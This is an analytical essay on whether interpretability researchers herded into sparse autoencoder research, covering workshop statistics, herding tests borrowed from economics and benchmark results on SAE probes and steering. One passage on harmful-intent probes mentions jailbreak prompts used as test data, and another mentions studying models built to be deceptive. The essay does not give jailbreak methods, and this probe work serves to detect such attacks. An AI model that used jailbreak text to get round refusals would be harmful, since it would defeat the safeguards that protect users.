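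A coder who searched the final versions for citations of *Scaling Monosemanticity* could easily mistake a late addition for the reason for a project. The version submitted in May is the right one to code if OpenReview still shows it. Otherwise, the main method and main result are better evidence of the authors' original choice than the reference list, because they are harder to change in a few weeks.

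Adding the workshop papers to the forum series without correcting their dates would also overstate the summer 2024 peak. ruizheliUOA dates 20 of the 29 papers to 15 July 2024, the day after the deadline for final versions, so a quarterly series would count them in the third quarter although their authors submitted them in the second. One of the 20, a paper on finding circuits, is also on the list as a preprint dated 26 March, sixteen weeks earlier.

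### The later editions

One workshop can't show whether the share of SAE papers was rising or falling. The workshop was held again at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025 and was scheduled for ICML in Seoul in July 2026, but the public figures for those editions are incomplete.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 29 May 2024 | 22 August 2025 | 8 May 2026 |
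| Submissions | more than 140 | not found | about 800, second-hand |
| Accepted papers | 93 | not found | just under 200, second-hand |
| Attendance | not found | over 600 | not found |
| Breakdown by topic | not found | not found | not found |

The submission and acceptance figures for 2026 come from a repost of remarks by Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a panellist at the 2024 workshop. They have no known first-hand source. ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), a copy of the organisers' site from before the event, includes neither number.

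If Biderman's figures are right, submissions grew almost sixfold in two years while the acceptance rate fell from about two thirds to a quarter. The accepted papers would then tell us much less about what people were working on. Suppose 60 of 200 accepted papers were on SAEs, the same 30% as in the earlier illustration. Without data on the other 600 submissions, the share of all submissions that were on SAEs could be anywhere from 7.5% to 82.5%.

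The total also covers different kinds of papers in different editions. In 2024 the organisers turned away papers that a peer-reviewed conference had already accepted. For 2026, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed papers already accepted to the main ICML conference, according to its newsletter. These papers are likely to be more polished than typical workshop papers and may cover different topics, so the SAE share could change even if researchers kept working on the same things.

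Later workshop announcements also did less to invite work on SAEs. In the July 2025 newsletter (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), the organisers invited any paper that made a convincing case for how it advanced the field, and named no method. A day before the deadline, they sent the workshop's *Reminder* (2025), which listed "Expanded Scope" first among the points they wanted to stress. For 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches".

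A lower SAE share in 2025 than in 2024 could therefore have at least three explanations: researchers had left the topic, the organisers had stopped singling it out, or the wider scope had brought in more papers on other topics. Only the first bears directly on herding. Comparing the number of SAE submissions as well as their share would help test the third, because a wider scope lowers the share without reducing the number.

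The editions are also small enough for chance to matter. For example, the share of SAE papers might fall from 30% (28 of 93) to 20% (40 of 200), using invented counts again. Even if the underlying share had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in about one in 18 comparisons. Comparing two complete lists of accepted papers could therefore detect a collapse of interest in SAEs but might easily miss a moderate decline.

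The series also can't show when a decline began, because it has no edition between July 2024 and December 2025, the period in which SAE posts on LessWrong fell steeply. Other events could help fill the gap, such as the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, which held its second meeting in Boston in August 2025. Its site, NEMI (2025), has a public list of accepted work. The workshop is regional and draws different attendees, so its SAE share shouldn't be combined with the Vienna figure in one series. Comparing its first and second meetings would be fairer, if the titles from the first are also available.

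## Testing whether researchers followed one another

Even a complete count of SAE papers in all three records would not show why people wrote them. If 60% of a field works on one method, the researchers may have copied one another, or they may have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence. Social scientists have struggled for decades to distinguish these explanations, mostly in studies of schools, friendships and stock markets, and several of their tests also apply to research topics.

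### Why a high share can't settle the question

Economists call the difficulty the reflection problem. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) considers people whose behaviour may depend on the average behaviour of their group. That average is made up of their own behaviour, so it tends to reflect what they do whether or not anyone responds to it.

A simple version of his model, applied to a laboratory, is

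a researcher's share of time on SAEs = b × the laboratory's average share + the share her own evidence supports

where b measures how much she follows her colleagues. Suppose everyone in the laboratory has the same evidence and spends 60% of her time on SAEs (the numbers are invented). If b is 0, their evidence supports 60%. If b is 0.5, their evidence supports only 30%, and half of the laboratory's average supplies the other 30%. Both versions fit perfectly. Adding a second laboratory with an average of 20% doesn't help, because its members' evidence could support either 20% or 10%.

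To test whether researchers followed one another, we'd need a measure of each researcher's own evidence, such as how well her first SAE experiment went, that varies within laboratories as well as between them. We'd also need to know whose behaviour she pays attention to, which could be that of her laboratory, the other students in her training programme or everyone on LessWrong. Manski shows that we can't tell from data on behaviour alone which group influences her, or whether any does.

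He also separates two effects that are easy to confuse. A teenager may be more likely to leave school because many of her classmates leave, or because of the kinds of families her classmates come from. Similarly, a researcher may take up SAEs because many colleagues have, or because one colleague happens to be good at training them, and only the first could be herding.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that knowing who knows whom usually doesn't help establish whether one person followed another. In its example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, but they may also have become friends through a thrill-seekers' club or a shared love of roller coasters, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Similarly, two friends who both train SAEs could have met at an interpretability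 workshop, share a taste for large engineering projects, or have downloaded *Gemma Scope* in the same week. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both problems, similarity between friends and shared surroundings, as nearly ubiquitous.

Shalizi and Thomas demonstrated the problem by simulating 400 people who did not influence one another. Each person had a hidden trait that shaped their behaviour, and people tended to name a friend with a similar trait. In a standard regression, friends' past behaviour still predicted people's present behaviour, and the estimated effect had the same sign in 4,010 of 5,000 runs.

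A cleverer test uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. In research, the equivalent is a student who follows the work of a famous scientist who has never heard of her. In the simulation, the difference between the two directions was positive in about 77% of runs, although with no influence it should have been positive in about half.

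One remedy is to measure the hidden trait, but this is rarely possible. Another, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Elwert and Christakis, is to find people who are just as similar but couldn't have influenced each other. In SAE research, these might be students whom the same mentor chose in different years and who never met. If students from the same year resemble one another more than students from different years do, the extra resemblance may come from influence or from events that year.

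Since no single test gets around these problems completely, it makes sense to run several that go wrong in different ways.

| Test | Main data | Could someone run it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves into and out of SAEs | Each author's topics before and after | Yes, after labelling authors' earlier papers |
| Adoption curve | Date of each author's first SAE project | Yes, with rough starting dates |
| Timing around publications | Monthly counts of SAE work and of other interpretability work | Partly, because the forum totals are missing |
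| Reaction to bad news | What SAE authors worked on next | Yes |
| Newcomers, veterans and near-duplicates | Publication histories and abstracts | Yes |
| Asking researchers | A survey, or plans they wrote at the time | Yes, but memories of 2023 are fading |

### Counting moves into and out of a topic

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, wanted to know whether pension fund managers tended to buy and sell the same stocks at the same time. Their measure, for one stock in one quarter, is

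H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of managers who bought the stock and S is the number who sold it. p is the proportion of buyers we'd expect without herding, calculated from all the stocks traded that quarter. AF is an allowance for chance, equal to the average gap we'd expect between the actual proportion of buyers and p if every manager chose independently.

For research topics, B becomes the number of authors who moved into a topic and S the number who left it. An author who changes topic within the field joins one topic and leaves another, so p is one half. Newcomers to the field join a topic without leaving one, so they need a separate count.

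Suppose 30 authors moved into SAEs in one year and 10 moved out. The gap is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. With 40 movers, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.06, so H is about 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19.

H for SAEs looks very large next to the figures for pension funds. Lakonishok and colleagues studied 341 managers from 1985 to 1989 and found an average H of 0.027 and a median of 0.001, which they read as virtually no herding outside small stocks. But they averaged over every stock, whereas anyone who measures SAEs has picked the topic because it was popular. If each move is a coin toss, a given topic has only about a 0.2% chance of a split of 30 to 10 or worse, in either direction, in a given quarter, but the chance of at least one such split among 12 topics over 8 quarters is about 19%. It makes more sense to compare H for SAEs with H for every other topic in the field.

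The unit of counting matters even more. Lakonishok and colleagues counted the 341 managers rather than their 769 funds because funds under the same manager usually held similar stocks. Laboratories raise the same issue. If 17 of the 30 authors who moved into SAEs worked for one laboratory and its leaders reassigned them, those 17 moves count as one decision, which leaves 14 decisions to move in against 10 to move out. The gap falls to 0.083 and the allowance for luck rises to 0.081, so H is practically zero.

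H can also be high without any copying. Suppose all 40 authors read *Scaling Monosemanticity* independently and it convinced three quarters of them. About 30 would move into SAEs, and H would again be about 0.19 on average. Lakonishok and colleagues list reactions to the same signals as one cause of what they call herding, and note that such herding can be useful in a market because prices adjust sooner.

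*Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (Jurkatis, 2022) confirmed the problem in simulations where traders chose independently but some stocks were more attractive than others. The measure averaged 2.6% with 10 traders per stock and 5.6% with 100, although the stocks differed in attractiveness by the same amount in both cases. In a growing field, the measure could therefore rise every year without any change in how people choose.

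When he did add herding, the measure came out 20% to 100% too low, partly because it subtracts an allowance for chance from everyone, including the people who herded. He recommends using it only to test whether the splits vary more than chance would allow, and found that the older binomial variance test is usually better at detecting such variation. *Measuring herding intensity* is more optimistic, arguing that the true value lies between the original measure and a later replacement.

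The amount of herding found also depends on the population studied. Merli and Roger (2011) applied both measures to 87,373 individual French investors between 1999 and 2006 and found strong herding, which tended to persist in the same stocks from one period to the next. Persistence is worth checking for in SAE research too, although a run of good papers would also produce it.

Some economists skip such measures and fit a full model of how traders learn. Cipriani and Guarino did this and estimated that herding kept the price an average of 4% further from the asset's fundamental value than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can do this for research topics yet, because they have no price and no agreed fundamental value.

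### The shape of the adoption curve

An alternative to counting moves is to look at how adoption speeds up and slows down. The economist Peyton Young distinguishes three ways for a new practice to spread. In contagion, people adopt it after contact with someone who already has. In social influence, they adopt it once enough other people have. In learning from results, they adopt it once earlier adopters' outcomes convince them that it works.

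In the simplest model of contagion, the number of new adopters in each period is

c × A × (1 − A/N)

where A is the number of people who have adopted, N is the number who might, and c measures how easily the practice spreads. With c at 0.5 and N at 100 (invented), the number of adopters grows by 45% per period when 10 people have adopted, by 25% when 50 have, and by 5% when 90 have. The percentage growth falls from the start.

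Social influence can produce a different curve. If many researchers wait until a fifth of their colleagues use SAEs, adoption rises slowly to 20% and then quickly. Adoption driven by learning from results also starts slowly, because there are few results early on. It can speed up even after a period with no new adopters, since existing adopters keep publishing. A percentage growth rate that rises partway through is therefore evidence against simple contagion, but it doesn't show whether researchers were waiting for colleagues or learning from results, and a big announcement could also cause it.

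The closest public data is the quarterly number of SAE posts on LessWrong. After the first few posts, the fastest percentage growth came in early 2024, when posts doubled from 9 to 18, so at first sight this doesn't look like simple contagion. But with numbers this small, the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a fivefold rise. One person can also write several posts, so the number of posts doesn't show how many people took up SAEs. A proper test would use the date of each author's first SAE post or paper and leave out later ones.

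To separate influence from learning, researchers need to measure results as well as popularity. In *Popularity and Performance*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2014) measured both on eToro, a website where people trade with real money and can automatically copy other users' trades. They followed 24,587 users over 100 days in 2011. For each user on each day, they recorded how many people were copying that user, how well the user's recent trades had done, and how many copiers the user gained by the next day.

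Popular traders gained more copiers, and so did successful ones. Good performance also attracted noticeably more new copiers to a trader who already had one than to a trader who had none.

Krafft and colleagues explain this with a model in which people copy a trader with a probability equal to their confidence that she is good. The number of copiers then summarises the evidence so far. If a good week raises everyone's confidence by 10%, a trader with 10 copiers gains one more and a trader with 100 gains ten. So popular traders may gain more copiers than others "for good reason", as they put it.

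The study's result covers only growth in a trader's number of copiers, because the researchers dropped days when a trader lost copiers. They also had to reconstruct the popularity and performance figures, because they didn't know exactly what users had seen on screen.

In interpretability, the test would be whether a good result attracts more people to SAEs than an equally good result does to an obscure method. Running it for 2023 and 2024 would require a score that works for both methods, and the field couldn't agree on one even for SAEs. A positive result still wouldn't prove herding, because in Krafft and colleagues' model popularity is itself evidence of a method's quality.

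### Timing around major publications

Dates are easier to get than quality scores. SAE work should jump suddenly if researchers were responding to a common cause, such as a major paper, and spread more gradually if they were copying one another.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on 21 May 2024. Posts under LessWrong's SAE tag averaged 6.4 a month from January to May and nearly doubled to 12.3 a month from June to September. The size of the increase depends heavily on which months are compared. Posts rose sharply from 3 in May to 10 in June, but there had been 11 in April.

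OpenAI's paper, the ICML workshop and a planned MATS round also fell in that summer, so the dates alone can't show which event mattered.

Timing is more useful for ruling causes out. Google DeepMind released the *Gemma Scope* SAEs on 31 July and the paper in August, so they can't explain why July was the busiest month on the tag page. Posts then fell from 17 in July to an average of 11 a month in August and September and 8 a month in the last quarter. If free SAEs had brought many new people to the forum, posts should have increased. The SAEs may have had more effect on papers, which take longer, or on people who never post on LessWrong.

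A comparison group makes this kind of reasoning much stronger. One explanation for the stock market crash of October 1987, which Sornette reviews in *Critical Market Crashes*, blamed automatic selling by computers. Markets without computer trading crashed too, some of them harder than the American market, so computer trading can't have been the whole explanation. For SAEs, the comparison group would be posts on other interpretability methods. If the number of those posts also doubled in the summer of 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* probably wasn't the reason.

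A clear jump in SAE adoption after a paper wouldn't rule out copying. Sornette believes that stock market crashes build up for months as investors imitate one another, and that the event on the day only triggers them. He points out that American stock prices had risen 31.4% in the nine months before October 1987. *Scaling Monosemanticity* might similarly have led many researchers to adopt SAEs because their colleagues had already partly persuaded them. To check, a coder could look for earlier signs of interest, such as forum comments or abandoned code, among those who adopted SAEs right after the paper.

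### Reaction to bad news

If researchers took up SAEs through an information cascade, they should leave quickly after one credible failure, while those who came for the tools, or who had spent a year learning to train SAEs, should leave more slowly. The obvious event for testing this is Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

SAE posts on LessWrong were already falling by about a third per quarter before the announcement. At that rate, the next two quarters would have had about 12 and 8 posts, and they had 12 and 6. Posting did not drop suddenly below this trend after the announcement, which counts against a cascade in which researchers kept following one another until one laboratory reported bad news.

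This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the earlier fall largely disappears if the summer 2024 peak was only a temporary bump. Researchers might also have heard about disappointing results privately, months earlier, and posts appear some time after researchers choose what to work on.

A fast exit from SAE research would have been ambiguous anyway, because people can also copy a decision to leave. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study by Zhang in which patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Google DeepMind published its results and also announced its decision to move away from SAEs, so researchers who then dropped them could have been learning from the results or herding by following a famous team.

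It would be better to follow people than posts, by checking whether each person with an SAE paper or post before the announcement also chose SAEs for their next new project. In an invented example, 70% of these people stayed with SAEs in the year before the announcement and 40% in the year after, while the figures for people working on circuits were 65% and 60%. The SAE figure fell by 30 points and the circuits figure by 5, so about 25 points of the fall are specific to SAEs.

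The same table could help show why people stayed with SAEs. If those who used ready-made SAEs left at the same rate as those who had trained their own, free tools and sunk effort were probably not the reasons people stayed. Whoever codes the data has to count moves to transcoders separately and track people who stop publishing. Most of the data is already on arXiv and the forum.

SAE papers continued for longer than forum posts did. This could be because researchers were slow to leave the topic or because new ones arrived from language processing. An easy check that would help distinguish these explanations is whether the people who wrote the 2026 papers had worked on SAEs before.

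### Newcomers, veterans and near-duplicates

If newcomers copy more than veterans, they should choose a popular method more often. The comparison should include only people who are choosing at the same time, because many veterans may be finishing work they began earlier. Suppose 45 of 100 newcomers publish on SAEs in one year, against 25 of 100 veterans (these numbers are also invented). If only 60 of the veterans started anything new that year, and the 25 were among them, the veterans' figure rises to 42% and the gap almost disappears.

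Even a real gap between groups could mislead us about its cause. In a second simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person one of two fixed traits and made people who shared a trait more likely to know one another. Everyone's first choice was random, regardless of trait. People then copied randomly chosen acquaintances, and after a few hundred steps one choice had become associated with one of the traits. In the run they describe, the association later reversed.

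Newcomers to interpretability mostly meet other newcomers, in training programmes and graduate schools. They might work on SAEs more often than veterans because of who they happened to know, even if SAEs suited both groups equally well and both copied their peers to the same extent. Comparing several separate groups of newcomers could test this. If all of them favour SAEs, something about the method or about being new probably explains it. Large differences between groups would suggest local copying, or mentors with different tastes.

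The order of adoption is easier to establish. Anthropic's team, who are experienced by the field's standards, say they tried the alternatives first, so at least one early choice probably rested on direct evidence. One team is far too small a sample to characterise the early adopters as a whole. In perhaps a week, a coder could list the first 50 or so SAE authors and record what each had published before.

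Near-duplicate projects can also be evidence of herding. We'd expect many almost identical projects if researchers copy a topic without much thought, whereas researchers who see promise in a method for their own reasons should take it in different directions. To test this, we can use software to score how similar two abstracts are, then compare the average score for pairs of SAE papers with the average for pairs on another topic of about the same size and age. The comparison is needed because papers on any one topic share vocabulary, which raises their similarity scores.

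The dates of near-duplicates matter as much as their number. For example, the two forum posts on Matryoshka SAEs almost certainly came out too close together for one group to have copied the other. If most near-duplicates are this close together, they show that researchers had the same information and didn't know about each other's plans. A near-duplicate that appears six months after a well-known paper and changes one detail is stronger evidence that researchers followed one another. Even then, it may be a useful replication, so a person has to read it.

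### Asking researchers what they believed

Every test so far relies on researchers' behaviour to infer their reasons. Manski lists two other sources of evidence on social influence: controlled experiments and what people say about their own choices.

Behaviour can conceal beliefs, even in science. Weatherall and O'Connor give an example from the early history of variolation, which protected people from smallpox by giving them a mild infection through a scratch. The physician Charles Maitland had overseen a successful variolation in Turkey in the early eighteenth century, but he hesitated to perform one in front of his British colleagues. Someone counting the British physicians who performed variolations would have put him with the sceptics. Weatherall and O'Connor think conformity played a part in his hesitation, but admit that nobody can be sure.

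A survey could ask SAE researchers which methods seemed most promising before they chose, what evidence they had at the time, how many others they thought were working on SAEs, and how much time the available tools saved them. Suppose 100 people who took up SAEs reply. Sixty say SAEs looked best on their own evidence, 25 preferred another method but chose SAEs because the tools saved time, and 15 preferred another method but chose SAEs for some other reason. Only these 15 may have herded, and with 100 replies the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 23%.

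The main weakness of a survey is that it relies on memory. After the disappointing results of 2025, researchers who had been enthusiastic may remember doubts they didn't have at the time. People also like to think they reached their own conclusions, so a survey would probably understate copying. Those who have left the field are the hardest to reach and may have the most to say about why they joined.

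An experiment avoids some of these problems. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention field experiments with professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade, who followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. A similar experiment would work in interpretability. The experimenter would show researchers short descriptions of unfamiliar methods with some early results, tell a randomly chosen half that many groups are already working on one of them, and ask everyone which method they would spend six months on.

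With 100 people in each half, a rise from 40% to 60% in the popular method's share would show up clearly about four times out of five. The field's workshop drew over 600 people in 2025, so finding 200 participants is realistic. The experiment would show whether researchers respond to popularity when the evidence is held fixed, but not how many of them did so in 2024. Choosing a method on a form is also a much smaller commitment than spending six months working on it.

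Plans written in 2024 would be better evidence about that year than anything people say now. Many applicants for the summer 2024 round of MATS probably had to explain in writing what they wanted to work on and why. The organisers could have two coders read a sample of those explanations and count how many mention a result, a tool, or simply that everyone was working on SAEs. They could publish the totals without naming anyone.

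## Whether the results justified the effort

Even if we knew why people chose SAEs, we would still need to find out whether SAEs were worth choosing. Convergence on a method is rational only if the method is productive or people had good reason to expect it to be. A researcher who chose her topic in early 2024 couldn't have read the disappointing tests of 2025, so we should judge her choice separately from its outcome.

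A research bet can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SAEs had a 10% chance of transforming interpretability, worth 100 points, and would otherwise be worth 2, while a safer method was certain to be worth 8. The expected value of SAEs is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, so they are the better choice, even though they will look like a mistake afterwards nine times out of ten. If the chance of success is only 5%, their expected value falls to 6.9 and the safer method is better. The break-even point is about 6%, and nobody could have estimated the chance that precisely. A little extra optimism picked up from other researchers could therefore have changed the decision.

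Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar bet when it cut back its SAE work in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability.

### What a careful researcher could expect in early 2024

The case for SAEs in early 2024 rested mostly on their features. These scored better than neurons when a language model tried to describe them, and many made sense to anyone who looked at examples. Well-informed people were also committing their time to the method. In spring 2024, Google DeepMind's team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

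SAEs also had at least one practical success. Sam Marks and his colleagues had a classifier that relied on gender when classifying people's biographies. They looked through the SAE features it used and removed the ones about gender, without needing labelled examples that isolated gender.

Even Stephen Casper, a prominent critic, praised that result. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions, with probabilities, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out sixteen days later, and he scored it in a LessWrong post, *EIS XIII* (2024). Each achievement to which he had given probability p added 1 − p to the score if it happened and subtracted p if it didn't. Three of the ten happened and the total was −0.74, which means his probabilities added up to 3.74 and the paper achieved slightly less than he had expected.

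He mainly objected that Anthropic had not shown SAEs beating other methods at any practical task. He was also starting to wonder whether the research served safety or the company's image. Still, he wrote, "I don't think that SAE research is misguided," and he didn't tell people to stop.

One reader commented that people on Twitter overrated the paper. Another defended Anthropic's priorities, arguing that only a laboratory could find out whether SAEs worked on a large model, while independent researchers could run some of the other experiments. If so, outsiders who wanted to work on SAEs in mid-2024 could have added most by comparing them with rival methods.

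Few papers in 2024 reported that SAEs had failed at a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists three cases in which SAEs had helped with such a task and only two in which they had not, both from autumn 2024. In one, SAE features were worse than neurons at separating geographical facts, and in the other they were worse than existing methods at removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (October 2024) found that SAE features in small models trained on artificial languages looked meaningful, but changing them did not have the intended effects on the models' output.

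A careful researcher in early 2024 therefore had good evidence that SAE features were often interpretable, but very little evidence about whether they were useful. Joining the work on SAEs to find out was reasonable, but it was harder to justify for someone who took interpretable features as proof that SAEs were useful.

Some of the early evidence was also weaker than it looked. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Heap and others, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In several settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. The technology for this check existed before 2025. The gender result is also less impressive than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words from the text works well too. Marks accepts that the task is easier than he had thought, but still thinks interpretability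 could solve harder versions.

A strong alternative to SAEs was also available early. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post recalled a 2023 MATS project that used a very simple method, subtracting the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. The resulting direction worked well for both detecting the concept and steering the model. SAEs were so new that the team didn't include them in the comparison, and the finding appeared only as one figure in a larger paper.

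### Detecting concepts that people can name

The broadest test of SAEs so far concerns probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher who already had five standard kinds of classifier would gain anything from SAEs. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had made the front page. The standard classifiers read the raw activations, while the SAE probes read only the 16 or 128 features whose values differed most between yes and no examples. For most of the comparisons, the team used validation examples to pick the best method for each task, first from the standard classifiers alone and then with SAE probes included. They then compared the two picks on new examples.

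With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs didn't help when data were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They also did worse on average than logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, when some training labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English. Its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French.

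Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes had a slight advantage on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such a result. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both they and the baseline probes used only the last token of a text. Letting SAE probes use the whole text raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baseline probes could use the whole text too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team writes that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for stronger baselines, which was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

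Google DeepMind's team chose one safety-relevant task, detecting whether a user wants to do harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

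The SAE probes did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which scored 0.999 even on the new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was lost information, since a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the originals.

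Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered other groups' failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge, and the small number of convincing successes. They gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and turned to topics such as comparing models and studying models built to be deceptive. They kept SAEs as a tool and did not rule out returning to basic research on them.

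Marks objected that the test didn't really measure the quality of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. The test also depends on the assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Another reader thought the comparison was unfair because a probe trained on clean examples of harmful intent is close to the ideal tool for finding it, whereas an SAE picks out whatever concepts the model itself uses, which may be slightly different. A co-author of the post replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap between probes and SAEs counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

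The reply is convincing for anyone who wants to detect a particular concept. If they can name the concept and collect examples of it, they should start with an ordinary probe. The objections are more convincing about the original purpose of SAEs, which was to discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### Steering models and locating causes

SAEs have also performed poorly as a way to control what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts at each of four places in the models. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

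Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs were not competitive. They did worse than even the difference between average activations, the simple method from 2023, both in this test and in a separate test of detecting concepts.

The simple method used 144 labelled examples of each concept, while the SAEs used none. A language model can write that many examples for less than a cent, so not needing labels saves very little once a researcher knows which concept she wants.

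In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs by relying on poor descriptions of the features. They matched features to topics using user-tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength of each edit separately. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still fell short of prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches, so the result shows what well-chosen features can do, not typical ones. The procedure also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

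CLaS-Bench, a 2026 test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, produced the most lopsided result. The score combined whether the answer was in the right language with whether it stayed relevant. A direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one computed in the same way from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two scores come from different layers of the model, 20 and 25, because the available layers and the selection differed. The raw direction was clearly the better option in practice, but we can't tell how much of the 42-point gap is due to the SAE.

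*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, reports the result that bears most directly on the original argument for SAEs. One part of it tests methods for finding where a model stores a quantity that it needs for a task. Researchers check a proposed location by changing the stored value and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. A method that learns the location from labelled data did best, and SAE features were no better than neurons.

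Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to be the wrong units, so a tie with neurons is a poor result. SAE features may still be easier to understand. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a study that found them more likely than neurons to respond to a single concept. But a feature can be easy to describe without being the part of the model that produces its behavior.

The benchmark was later the basis for a public competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the entries that improved most on this part used non-linear methods, which, unlike SAEs, don't assume that each concept is a single direction. Training SAEs better may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

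### Finding what nobody was looking for

The clearest successes of SAEs are in discovery. While Smith and colleagues prepared their harmful-intent data, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the ordinary probe that later beat the SAEs. They doubt they would have caught the error with linear probes alone.

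Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature responded to bad grammar but repeatedly failed to match the labels. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for about a quarter of them. Another feature showed that the computer-written texts in a different dataset tended to end in a full stop, while the human ones tended to end in a space.

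In both cases, however, the team found it could have reached the same conclusion by checking which texts an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. The SAE was more convenient because someone had already trained it and posted descriptions of its features online. It can also show several separate patterns at once, whereas a probe learns only one.

Discovery is harder to score than detection because nobody can list in advance the surprises a method should find, and one good anecdote doesn't show how many hours other people spent on features that led nowhere. A fair test would give teams with and without SAEs the same amount of time to find problems planted in a set of models or datasets. Marks mentions a similar exercise, an "auditing game", in which searching the training data by meaning proved a strong alternative to SAEs.

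Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar position in their survey. They advise starting with an ordinary probe when the aim is to predict something known, and including plain activation directions when the aim is control. SAEs are more attractive when one set of features can serve many questions or reveal something new. They also find that many studies seem to contradict each other because they set up their comparisons differently.

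| What differs | Example from the survey |
|---|---|
| The goal | Removing language features helps a search engine match texts across languages, but controlling a model's output language means strengthening them |
| The rival method | SAE classifiers beat classifiers that read only the last token, but their advantage shrank against ones that read the whole text |
| The information available | One method for repairing wrong answers uses the right answer to choose its edits, so its success rate isn't comparable with that of a method that has to find errors itself |
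| The prompt | In one study of sentiment, the gain was 37 points with one wording of the prompt and 3 with another |
| When the edit applies | Constantly strengthening refusal features can damage unrelated abilities, so newer methods edit only when a request calls for it |

These differences might explain the disagreements, but they don't establish what caused any of them. To find the causes, someone would have to change one thing at a time, for example by comparing SAE features with raw activations using the same labels, layers and amount of tuning.

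### Over-investment or overcorrection

The people who know the method best disagree about what to do next. Smith and colleagues "speculate" that the field is somewhat over-invested in SAEs. They would like to see less work on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. Another researcher in the discussion, who had worked on the early experiments, thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment, even after that week's progress on a related method.

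Adrià Garriga-Alonso disagrees in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He writes that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply he should do something else, which he considers an overcorrection. He admits that SAEs did not help his own research and still capture only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations. But he thinks they are the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a model uses, and that nobody can fully understand a model without finding those concepts.

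He also points out that an imperfect SAE can be useful if researchers track what it misses. When they trace a circuit, they can add a component that holds everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If that component matters for the behaviour, the SAE has missed something important. If it doesn't, they can trust the rest of the circuit a little more.

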